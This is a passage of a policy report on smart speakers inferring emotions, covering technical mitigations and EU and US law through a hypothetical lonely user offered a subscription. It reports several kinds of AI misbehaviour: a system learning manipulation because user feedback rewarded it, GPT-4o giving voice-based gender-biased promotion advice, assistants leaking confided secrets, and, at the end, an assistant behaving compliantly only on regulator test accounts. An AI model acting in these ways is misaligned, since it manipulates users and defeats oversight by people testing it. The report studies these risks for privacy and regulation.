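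Coarse data can also support inferences about emotion. Among the papers that Chowdhary and colleagues reviewed, one estimated drivers' emotions partly from the weather, the traffic and the temperature in the car. Others used the way people walk, or the light, sound and carbon dioxide in a room. The researchers who built these systems chose such data because they considered them less sensitive than faces, but still inferred emotions from them. In small studies, researchers have also predicted loneliness from motion and door sensors. Replacing a camera with a motion sensor therefore does much more to prevent embarrassing pictures than to prevent inferences from weeks of data about people's habits.

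### Processing data at home

If a device in the home analyzes a recording, the company doesn't need to receive it. According to Apple's description of its HomeKit system, a security camera that detects motion sends the clip over an encrypted local connection to an Apple device in the home. That device looks for significant events, and Apple cannot view the video.

Owners can also convert some older speakers. *How to take back your voice* (Schoutsen, 2026) lists projects that connect Amazon and Google speakers to Home Assistant, open software that lets the owner decide where the audio goes. One replacement circuit board for a Google speaker had raised $132,614 against a target of $8,000, a tiny sum compared with the smart speaker market. Schoutsen founded Home Assistant, so he has an interest in its success. Most people will get local processing only if manufacturers provide it.

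Devices can still infer people's states of mind when they process data locally. Local inference need not be less accurate, since a small open model was competitive with GPT-5.4 in the benchmark tests. A company could truthfully promise that "your voice never leaves the device" while its speaker analyzes recordings at home and sends the company only the word "exhausted". The promise would also be true if the speaker kept that word at home, chose when to make an offer, and reported only the sale.

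Nor does it protect people from a controlling partner who has access to the home hub.

### Removing emotion from the voice

A filter can alter speech before it reaches the company, so that a speech recogniser can still transcribe the words but an emotion classifier fails. In *Emotionless*, Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2019) trained a neural network to convert the features of happy and angry speech into those of neutral speech. They trained it in both directions, so that converting a recording to neutral and back had to produce something close to the original, which discourages the network from discarding the words along with the emotion. Other software then rebuilt the voice from the converted features.

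The speech filter that Aloufi and colleagues tested reduced the accuracy of an emotion classifier by about 96%. But Google's speech recogniser made roughly one mistake for every three words of the filtered speech, which is too many for a device that has to distinguish an alarm for five from an alarm for nine. The test used only about 40 recordings by actors, from a collection in which everyone says the same two sentences. It did not examine whether a company could detect emotion again by retraining its classifier on filtered speech.

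Their filter barely affected speaker recognition, so the company would still know who was talking. Voice anonymisation can do the reverse, hiding a speaker's identity while preserving their emotional state. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 competition to do this while also preserving the words. A company that truthfully says it anonymises voices may therefore still be able to detect that somebody is upset.

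Testa and colleagues took a more practical approach with DARE-GP, which leaves the voice alone and plays a quiet noise over it. The noise consists of several tones, each with its own frequency, volume, start and length. The researchers found the tones by artificial evolution:

1. They generated many candidate noises and mixed each one with recordings of emotional speech.
2. They scored each noise by how often it made a classifier misjudge the emotion while a speech recogniser still got the words right.
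3. They combined and altered the best noises and repeated the process for 40 generations.
4. They ran ten more generations on recordings of the people the noise was meant to protect.

A small computer beside the smart speaker listens for the wake word and starts the noise about 0.15 seconds later. The loudest noise measured 50 decibels in a room with background noise of 46.

Testa and colleagues tested the noise on seven classifiers that they had not used to design it. They counted a success only if the classifier recognised the emotion without the noise but not with it, and the transcript was still correct. The success rate was between 67% and 85% for six classifiers and 30% for the seventh, which used a learned speech representation called wav2vec. The wav2vec classifier was the most accurate without the noise and the closest in design to newer emotion recognisers, so 30% is probably the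 best guide to how well the method would work now.

The noise also worked through the air. With Amazon's Echo and Echo Dot, it succeeded 82% of the time when the voice came from one foot away and 71% of the time from nine feet. Alexa misheard fewer than 2% of the words. The voices were recordings of acted speech, played through a loudspeaker.

A noise evolved for one group of speakers did not work for others, so each household would need its own noise, made from recordings labelled by emotion. The researchers assumed that the company could not train its classifier to ignore the noise, because it would never have the clean speech or know the true emotions. This seems optimistic, since a company could add similar tones to its own labelled recordings and train on those.

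Soumik, Mithsara and colleagues (2025), in *Audio Editing Features as User-Centric Privacy Defenses*, tested a much simpler defense, changing the pitch and speed of speech with ordinary phone apps. They report that this hid emotion from neural networks and language models in three datasets, and that they also tested attempts to undo the edits. The method suits recordings that someone is about to upload. Commercial smart speakers don't let owners process the sound before it goes to the cloud, so an owner would have to record each request, edit it and play it back. When Testa and colleagues described a similar routine to 19 students, seven said they wouldn't use it.

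None of these filters hides what people reveal through their words. Testa and colleagues argued that this mattered little because spoken commands rarely contain emotion, and cited a 2019 study in which fewer than a tenth of requests to smart speakers were conversational. Their argument was reasonable for requests to set timers or play music, but it is much weaker for an assistant with which people discuss personal matters, such as a divorce, at length.

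### Training the model to refuse

A developer can also train the model not to answer certain questions about a speaker. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes training the model to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as those about the speaker's intelligence, race, occupation, religion or personality. The model may answer when a voice could plausibly reveal the trait, such as an accent, but should hedge by saying what the person "sounds like". This training raised the share of correct responses from 60% to 84%.

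Neither list includes emotion, although a model could easily place it in either. A person's tone is some evidence of how they feel, but not enough to be sure.

Researchers have since shown that refusals of this kind are incomplete. Even a model that never stated an inference could still use what it hears. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, had 43 synthetic voices speak the same sentence, "I consider myself a great construction worker", and asked GPT-4o whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 35% of the female ones. Other versions of the test showed less bias or none, so the pattern by gender is uncertain. But the words were identical and the researchers had turned off random variation in the answers, so the differences between answers must have come from the voices.

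An assistant could refuse to say whether a parent sounds exhausted and still become pushier when the parent sounds that way. Developers also have not agreed that models should refuse to infer emotion, since Google offers a setting that makes its models respond to tone.

### Giving the model only the words

He and colleagues argue that developers should instead decide whether the model needs access to the voice at all. They borrow the principle of least privilege, which dates from the 1970s in computer security and holds that each part of a system should have only the access its job requires. A PDF reader, for example, should not be able to turn on the microphone. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) similarly treats it as a privacy risk when a model infers, keeps or discloses more information than the task requires, including information about emotion and health.

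Older voice assistants met this standard almost by accident, because their language software worked from a transcript. Many newer models process the audio directly. He and colleagues suggest returning to transcripts for tasks where they are enough, such as adding coffee to a shopping list. A model working from a transcript would have given all 43 voices in their promotion test the same answer.

Some tasks do need sound. A language tutor has to hear how a learner pronounces a word, though it does not need the learner's age or mood. For such tasks, He and colleagues propose removing the sensitive features before the model receives the sound, but they say that doing this without losing useful information is an open problem. They also note that many public benchmarks give models higher scores for detecting emotion, which encourages developers to build in this ability.

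Critics could answer that better refusal training would be simpler than using two systems. He and colleagues accept that strong training might work in principle, but say that current training does not. They add that this approach suits speech unusually well because a transcript preserves most of a command's meaning, while a written description of a picture often loses important information.

Replacing audio with a transcript protects people most when they make short requests, because the words carry almost no emotion. It protects them less in conversation, since the best general audio model in the podcast benchmark kept most of its score when given only transcripts. The speech recogniser also still receives the full recording. If it runs on the company's servers, nothing technical stops the company from running an emotion classifier on the same recording, so it is best to transcribe speech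 in the home and upload only the text.

### Deleting the footage but keeping the inference

Apple is reportedly developing a home camera that goes quite far in limiting what it collects. It would use AI to analyse activity in the home without recording video (Tate, 2026, *Apple is reportedly building a smart home camera that won't record video*) and send the owner text descriptions instead (AppleInsider, 2026, *Apple's home camera will tell you who's home without showing video footage*). The camera could go on sale in 2027 (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple Planning AI Home Security Camera and Service for 2027*) and would reportedly use face recognition and infrared sensors to determine who is in a room (MacRumors, 2026, *Apple Reportedly Working on 'Small Sensor for Managing Home Security'*).

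This design would prevent some serious harms, since neither an employee nor an intruder who broke into the account could watch anybody getting dressed. But a sentence such as "Anna sat alone in the kitchen for two hours" would remain after the image was gone, and a seller or a jealous partner would want that information. Text also takes little storage space and is easy to search. Forty descriptions a day, each of 100 characters, come to about 1.5 million characters a year, which takes less space than many single photographs.

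Nobody can check the description without footage, so a wife whose camera wrongly reported a visitor would have no video to disprove it.

Short retention has the same weakness unless it covers whatever the software derived from the data. Deleting everything after 30 days would stop a system like OAK-Mind from comparing two fortnights at least 50 days apart. It would do little to hide three nights of bad sleep. But a company can delete each night's data promptly and still remember months of it in one number. Suppose that every morning the software updates a tiredness score s from last night's measurement x:

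new s = 0.9 × old s + 0.1 × x

It then deletes x. Nights more than a week old still make up 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the score, although the company holds no data from any of them. A useful deletion rule would therefore have to reset the score as well.

Stored conversations create a further risk in a shared home because the assistant can repeat them to other people. *VoxPrivacy* (2026) tests speech models for this. In one example, a user has confided that his brother is addicted to online gambling and has drained his savings. The test counts a later reply as a leak even if it only hints at the secret. Storing less of what people say would reduce this risk more reliably than training the model to be discreet.

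### Separating inferred states from sales

A company could let one part of the assistant use an inferred state and block another part from using it. For example, the software that dims the lights could read the label "exhausted", but the software that chooses offers could not. In the earlier example of a mediocre detector, this would remove the extra percentage point of successful offers but keep the dimmed lights.

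Complete separation is hard because the assistant's actions reveal the state that caused them. If the shopping software can read the device log, it may learn that people buy more on evenings when the assistant has dimmed the lights. It would then be targeting exhausted people without access to the label. To prevent this, the company would have to hide those actions from the shopping software too, or give it only the customer's request.

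An engineer can test the separation by feeding false states of mind to the lighting software in a random selection of homes. If the offers in those homes change, information about states of mind is reaching the software that makes the offers. The test would not detect this in a single model that both processes the voice and makes the offers, because it has no separate parts. The company would need another model for shopping that receives only text.

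Logs could let customers check some of what an assistant infers about them and how it uses those inferences. A useful entry would give the inferred state, the data behind it, what the assistant did in response and when the company will delete the inference. For example, it might record that the assistant inferred tiredness from a slow voice at 9:38 p.m. and dimmed the lights, and that the company will delete the inference at midnight. But a log would miss cases where a model responds to tone without labelling it. The log would also be a record of someone's moods, which is risky in a home with a controlling partner.

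### What the limits cost

Limits on inference can also block help that people want. Advocates of emotion recognition say that it could detect psychological distress or make driving safer, as Chowdhary and colleagues note. They respond that developers should stop assuming emotion inference is good in itself, and ask the people concerned which data they would accept. That is easier to do one use at a time, because different kinds of help need very different data:

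| Use | Least data that might be enough | Limits that would probably not prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert after a fall | Movement and position | No camera, local processing, quick deletion |
| Help in a crisis | The person's words | Masking the voice, giving the model a transcript |
| A considerate tone | The sound of the current request | Local processing, immediate deletion |
| Noticing depression | Weeks of sleep and movement | Local processing, separation from sales |

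Fall detection conflicts least with the limits because it depends on where a body is, not on how the person feels. A motion or radio sensor could raise the alarm without a camera. Microphones might also work without recording conversation. *CLEAR* (2026) cites a design for assisted living that removes speech and keeps the sounds of activities. *CLEAR* itself is about estimating the speech that still gets through, using the disagreement between several speech recognisers. People at risk of falling should be able to choose the sensor, because someone who finds a camera humiliating may unplug it.

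Crisis help is a harder case because somebody may say "I'm fine" in a voice that suggests otherwise, and a system that reads only transcripts would miss it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people each have one conversation, 100 of them are in crisis, and software finds 70 of those from their words. Adding voice analysis finds another 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 people who are not in crisis, which is about 100 false alarms for each extra person found. That rate may be acceptable if the assistant only asks whether people are all right, but it is far too high if the assistant calls the police. Designers have to decide what an alarm triggers before they decide whether the feature justifies listening to everyone's voice.

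Of an assistant's features, a considerate tone depends most directly on analysing the person's voice, and the assistant could use the same inference to choose when to sell. Software on the speaker could analyse the sound, pass on only an instruction to answer briefly and quietly, and discard the rest. That instruction still hints at the person's state, so the shopping software should not receive it.

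People can also get a gentler reply by asking for one. If a parent says "I'm exhausted, keep it short," the assistant doesn't need an emotion classifier, which could mistake a cold for exhaustion. But none of the voice filters would hide that statement, and a company that keeps only transcripts would still have it.

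## Legal limits on emotion inference and manipulation

A company that profits from timing offers to people's moods has little reason to limit what it infers unless the law requires it to. Suppose Maria and her brother share a flat in Lyon, and he set up their smart speaker. The speaker infers from her voice and long evening conversations that she is lonely. At 11 p.m. it offers her an AI companion for €15 a month. It states the price and terms correctly, and she says yes.

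In Europe, the AI Act covers how the speaker influences Maria and reads her emotions, data protection law covers the inference about her, and consumer law covers the sales offer.

### Manipulation and significant harm

The AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and so appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if this leads people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An authority can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

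The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret manipulation broadly. It can include messages tailored to a person's vulnerabilities, as well as influence that people notice but cannot resist, which could cover an obvious guilt trip. The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example when a system learned to manipulate because user feedback rewarded it, as happened in the simulated therapy conversations. A company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the company had taken appropriate precautions. The guidelines are not legally binding, according to a Commission official cited in BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*.

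Persuasion remains lawful. Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that a system is probably engaged in lawful persuasion, not prohibited manipulation, if it operates transparently, supports free and informed consent and complies with other laws. The speaker told Maria the price but not why it was making the offer at that moment, so its company could not easily claim to have been transparent.

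Significant harm is harder to establish. Maria will pay €180 a year, which most people could afford. She might come to depend on the companion and stop seeing friends. Psychological harm counts under the Act, but an authority would need months of evidence to show it. If the company sold 100,000 such subscriptions, it would take in €18 million a year, but it is unclear whether many small losses add up to significant harm under the Act.

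The authority would also have to show that the technique led to the decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6% of lonely customers subscribe when the company times its offers at random and 9% when it uses the inference. A third of the subscribers in the second group would not otherwise have signed up, but nobody can tell whether Maria is one of them. The best evidence would be a controlled comparison. Companies often run these to improve sales, so the authority might find this evidence in the company's own files. It can open a case itself or act on a complaint, but Maria will complain only if she suspects that the timing was deliberate.

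Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. People of any age and income can be lonely, so loneliness alone probably does not qualify. The ban could apply if Maria had dementia or was deep in debt, but the authority would still have to show significant harm.

### Reading emotions at home

A third ban, in Article 5(1)(f), covers AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It does not protect Maria in her living room. CMS's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Part II* gives the example of a call centre that tracks customers' emotions from their voices, which the ban allows. The speaker does something very similar. For a live-in nanny, the home is also a workplace, but it is unclear whether she could rely on the ban against a family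 with an emotion-reading camera, because the Act exempts people from users' obligations when their activity is purely personal.

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is legal, but other parts of the Act regulate it:

| Part of the AI Act | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5 | No banned manipulation, exploitation or emotion inference | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and when emotion recognition is operating | 2 August 2026 |
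| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | Manage risks, keep documentation and logs, allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties kept their original date. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment also added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, but these concern sexual images, not emotion.

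All of these rules on emotion depend on the AI Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current text, which defines it as a system that infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". Biometric data result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Software that measures the pitch and pauses in Maria's voice uses biometric data, unlike software that reads her typed messages. CMS lists emotion inference from written text as outside the ban.

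The definition does not settle whether an inference from transcribed speech is based on biometric data. The transcript comes from Maria's voice, but the inference relies on her words, so the company could argue that it has stopped using biometric data. Giving the model only a transcript protects people from analysis of their tone, but it could therefore also free the company from the rules on emotion recognition. The inferences might be only slightly less accurate, since general audio models rely mostly on the words.

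Stevens & Bolton note that the definition also excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. A speaker that detects exhaustion in a parent's voice and then offers a meal kit may therefore not count as an emotion recognition system. Loneliness is not a physical state, so the analysis of Maria's voice probably does count.

If so, the company must tell her about it. The duty falls on whoever uses the system professionally, including a company that runs it to choose offers. The company must also tell Maria's brother and any guest whose voice the system analyses. But somebody who buys an emotion-reading gadget for private use has no duty to tell visitors. An inspector can easily check whether a notice exists, but it is much harder to find out from outside whether a speaker without one is analysing emotions.

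The high-risk rules would help with this, because they require documents and logs that an authority can inspect. Under the Commission's guidelines, an emotion recognition system is high-risk even if it is meant for private use at home. But the company does not have to keep these records for the authority until December 2027. Even after that, the Act generally exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

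### Health data and consent in a shared home

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a practice the AI Act allows may still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR forbids companies from processing data about physical or mental health unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice has extended this protection to data from which sensitive facts can be inferred with enough likelihood. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct, so a company cannot defend itself by arguing that its detector is unreliable.

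The label "probably depressed" would clearly be health data. It is less clear whether "lonely" would be, because loneliness often accompanies depression but is not an illness. A score for "responds well to evening offers" could contain much the same information as these labels but look like ordinary marketing data.

If the inference is health data, the company needs Maria's explicit consent, and her brother cannot give it for her. The company could ask her when it first recognises her voice, but recognising her requires a voiceprint, which the GDPR also protects when a company uses it to identify someone. Dinner guests are unlikely to give explicit consent. In practice the company could lawfully infer such states only for people who have agreed, and would have to discard everyone else's speech before analysing it.

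Regulators can enforce the consent requirement more easily than the ban on manipulation, because the company has to demonstrate that it obtained consent. An authority can demand the stored inferences and the consent records, and Maria can request a copy of her own data. Nobody has to prove that the offer influenced or harmed her. She can also object to the use of her data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company must then stop. But if a model responds to a sad voice without labeling the emotion, there may be no stored inference to find.

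Regulators have so far tended to focus on failings that are easy to check. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) lists age verification as one of the failings. An investigator can test an age check by opening an account, but would need an experiment to test whether the app exploits loneliness.

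### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, has a lower threshold than the AI Act. It bans misleading and aggressive sales practices that are likely to make consumers buy something they would not otherwise have bought. An authority does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed, and the directive does not require significant harm. According to the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, even accurate information can be misleading if the way a seller presents it distorts the consumer's decision.

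One sign of an aggressive practice is that a seller knowingly exploits a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A company whose software has labelled Maria as lonely can hardly deny knowing it, but could argue that her loneliness was not serious enough to impair her judgement. The authority could make little use of the persuasion experiments to rebut this, because none of them tested whether people are easier to sell to when they are lonely.

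The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive, keeping the existing bans and adding rules for digital markets. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before it becomes law, and it would apply 12 months after entering into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

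Several articles of the proposal would affect the speaker:

- Article 5 would change the description of vulnerable consumers. It would add people in any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", which might include severe loneliness but probably not an ordinary lonely evening.
- Article 12 would stop all traders from using sensitive data, such as health data, to target advertisements based on profiling. Maria's protection would again depend on whether loneliness counts as health data.
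- Article 17 would require an off switch for features that encourage compulsive use, including some interactions with AI.
- Article 26 would cover assistants that can make purchases. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes a duty to disclose any conflict of interest and ask for confirmation, even if the customer has let the assistant buy things alone. This would stop the speaker from subscribing Maria without asking. It would not help with an offer she accepts because she is lonely.

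Osborne Clarke reports that the Commission had voiced concern about advertising that uses information on emotional or financial distress. The preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but Article 12 contains no such ban, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog.

If Maria were 15, the proposed EU KIDS Act, which the Commission presented in September 2026, would also matter. It would require companies to avoid simulating relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and would apply to general chatbots as well as companion chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) asks how a company can test for a harm that may emerge only over time. A regulator would have the same difficulty, and would probably have to follow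 young users for months or look for warning signs such as pleas not to leave.

### The same speaker in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on emotion inference. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a ban on unfair and deceptive practices. If the speaker's company had promised not to use voices for advertising, the sale to Maria would be deceptive. The FTC could prove this by comparing the promise with the company's internal records.

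If the company had not broken a promise, the FTC would have to show that the practice was unfair, meaning that it causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which its benefits do not outweigh. In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC said that a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so the small harm from each of 100,000 unwanted subscriptions would be less of an obstacle than under the AI Act. But the company would answer that Maria could have said no. To rebut this, the FTC would need evidence that the timing made refusal harder, such as results from the company's own sales experiments.

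The FTC can demand such evidence. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots work, including how they make money from users' engagement. Its completed cases have involved more visible conduct. In 2023 the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared customers' health data with advertisers despite promising privacy. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over allegations that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Investigators could document those practices from data transfers and web pages, but if a company times an honest offer for an evening when someone is lonely, there is no similar evidence outside the company.

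State laws fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers information about mental health, including what a company infers from other data by machine learning. A company must get consent to collect more of this information than a requested service needs, and people can sue over violations. Of American laws, the Act probably comes closest to covering the inference about Maria, though a court would still have to decide whether loneliness is a matter of mental health.

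Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act also lets people sue, and requires written consent to collect voiceprints and scans of face geometry. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Illinois law covers only data that can identify someone. A voiceprint that distinguishes Maria from her brother would be covered, but a score for sadness in her voice probably would not. The AI Act's definition of biometric data has no such condition.

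California's SB 243 has regulated companion chatbots since 1 January 2026. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it is human, must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind minors to take breaks. The law exempts stand-alone smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship with the user nor produce responses likely to stir emotions. Maria's speaker would lose that exemption once it offered her a companion. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires crisis procedures and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Mills adds that Connecticut has passed restrictions too, and that people in California can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. But a company could comply fully with the Californian and New York rules and still sell to lonely people at 11 p.m.

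A 2025 Utah law comes closer to banning that. It bars companies that offer mental-health chatbots from using what people type to choose or tailor advertisements. The law makes a partial exception for advertising the chatbot itself, and it does not cover assistants that nobody would think provide therapy. A regulator could test compliance fairly easily by describing different troubles to the chatbot and comparing the advertisements.

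For toys, the main federal protection is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which generally requires parents' consent before a company collects personal data from children under 13. In 2025, the FTC used it against Apitor, a robot toy maker it accused of letting a Chinese company collect children's locations. The Act regulates only data, so if parents consent to the collection, it doesn't prohibit a toy from pleading with a child not to leave. A California bill introduced in January 2026 proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with companion chatbots.

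### Banning the use of inferred emotion for sales

Campaigners in Europe want stricter rules than the Commission has proposed. *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a checklist from the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls for a ban on any personalisation that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. It notes that companies trade profiles with labels such as "fragile senior". *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), from the digital rights network EDRi, proposes presuming that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling.

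The best argument for a clear ban is that regulators have struggled to apply general principles case by case. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser to EDRi, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that many deceptive designs have kept spreading even though existing law already prohibits them. She also objects to relying on off switches, which leave people to protect themselves from features that companies design and test to hold their attention. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features off by default. BEUC would also make companies prove that they comply once a consumer reports possible misconduct. This would make a large difference in Maria's case, because the company holds the records she would need to prove her suspicion.

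The European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* reports that Apple, Google and TikTok dispute the need for new rules, having told the Commission that existing law already addresses these harms. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank with technology companies among its members, adds that the concept of vulnerability is vague and that who is vulnerable changes over time. A company that had to avoid exploiting vulnerable people might feel obliged to collect more data about people's health, money and state of mind to identify them.

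That objection is serious for a rule about vulnerable people, but it is much weaker against a ban on using inferred emotions for sales. The speaker's company could comply without working out whether Maria is vulnerable, either by never inferring that she is lonely or by keeping that inference away from the software that chooses offers. The Commission has tried to meet the same objection in its proposal by stating that traders need not process extra data to identify vulnerable consumers.

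A ban limited to sales would also preserve most of the useful services. The assistant could still dim the lights for a tired parent or suggest a crisis line to someone in despair. The ban would block some welcome offers, such as a dance class for a person who wants to meet people. The law could let people opt in to those offers, as long as they do so before the conversation in which the assistant is selling.

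Defining "inferred emotion" would be harder. The speaker's software might learn that people who talk for an hour after 10 p.m. buy more companions, without labelling anyone lonely. A ban on using the label would not cover this, and a ban on using anything that correlates with loneliness would outlaw advertising by time of day. Lawmakers could instead forbid companies to change their offers in response to signs of emotion in a person's words or voice. Companies could then still base an offer to Maria on the time of day, but not on her hour of talking.

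A regulator could test for a violation of that rule, without proving harm, by comparing the offers in paired conversations that differ only in how lonely the speaker sounds. But a company that recognised the test accounts could make its assistant comply for them, as Volkswagen made its cars comply in emissions tests. So the regulator would also need the power to run the comparison inside the company's live system, where the company cannot easily treat the regulator's conversations differently from Maria's.
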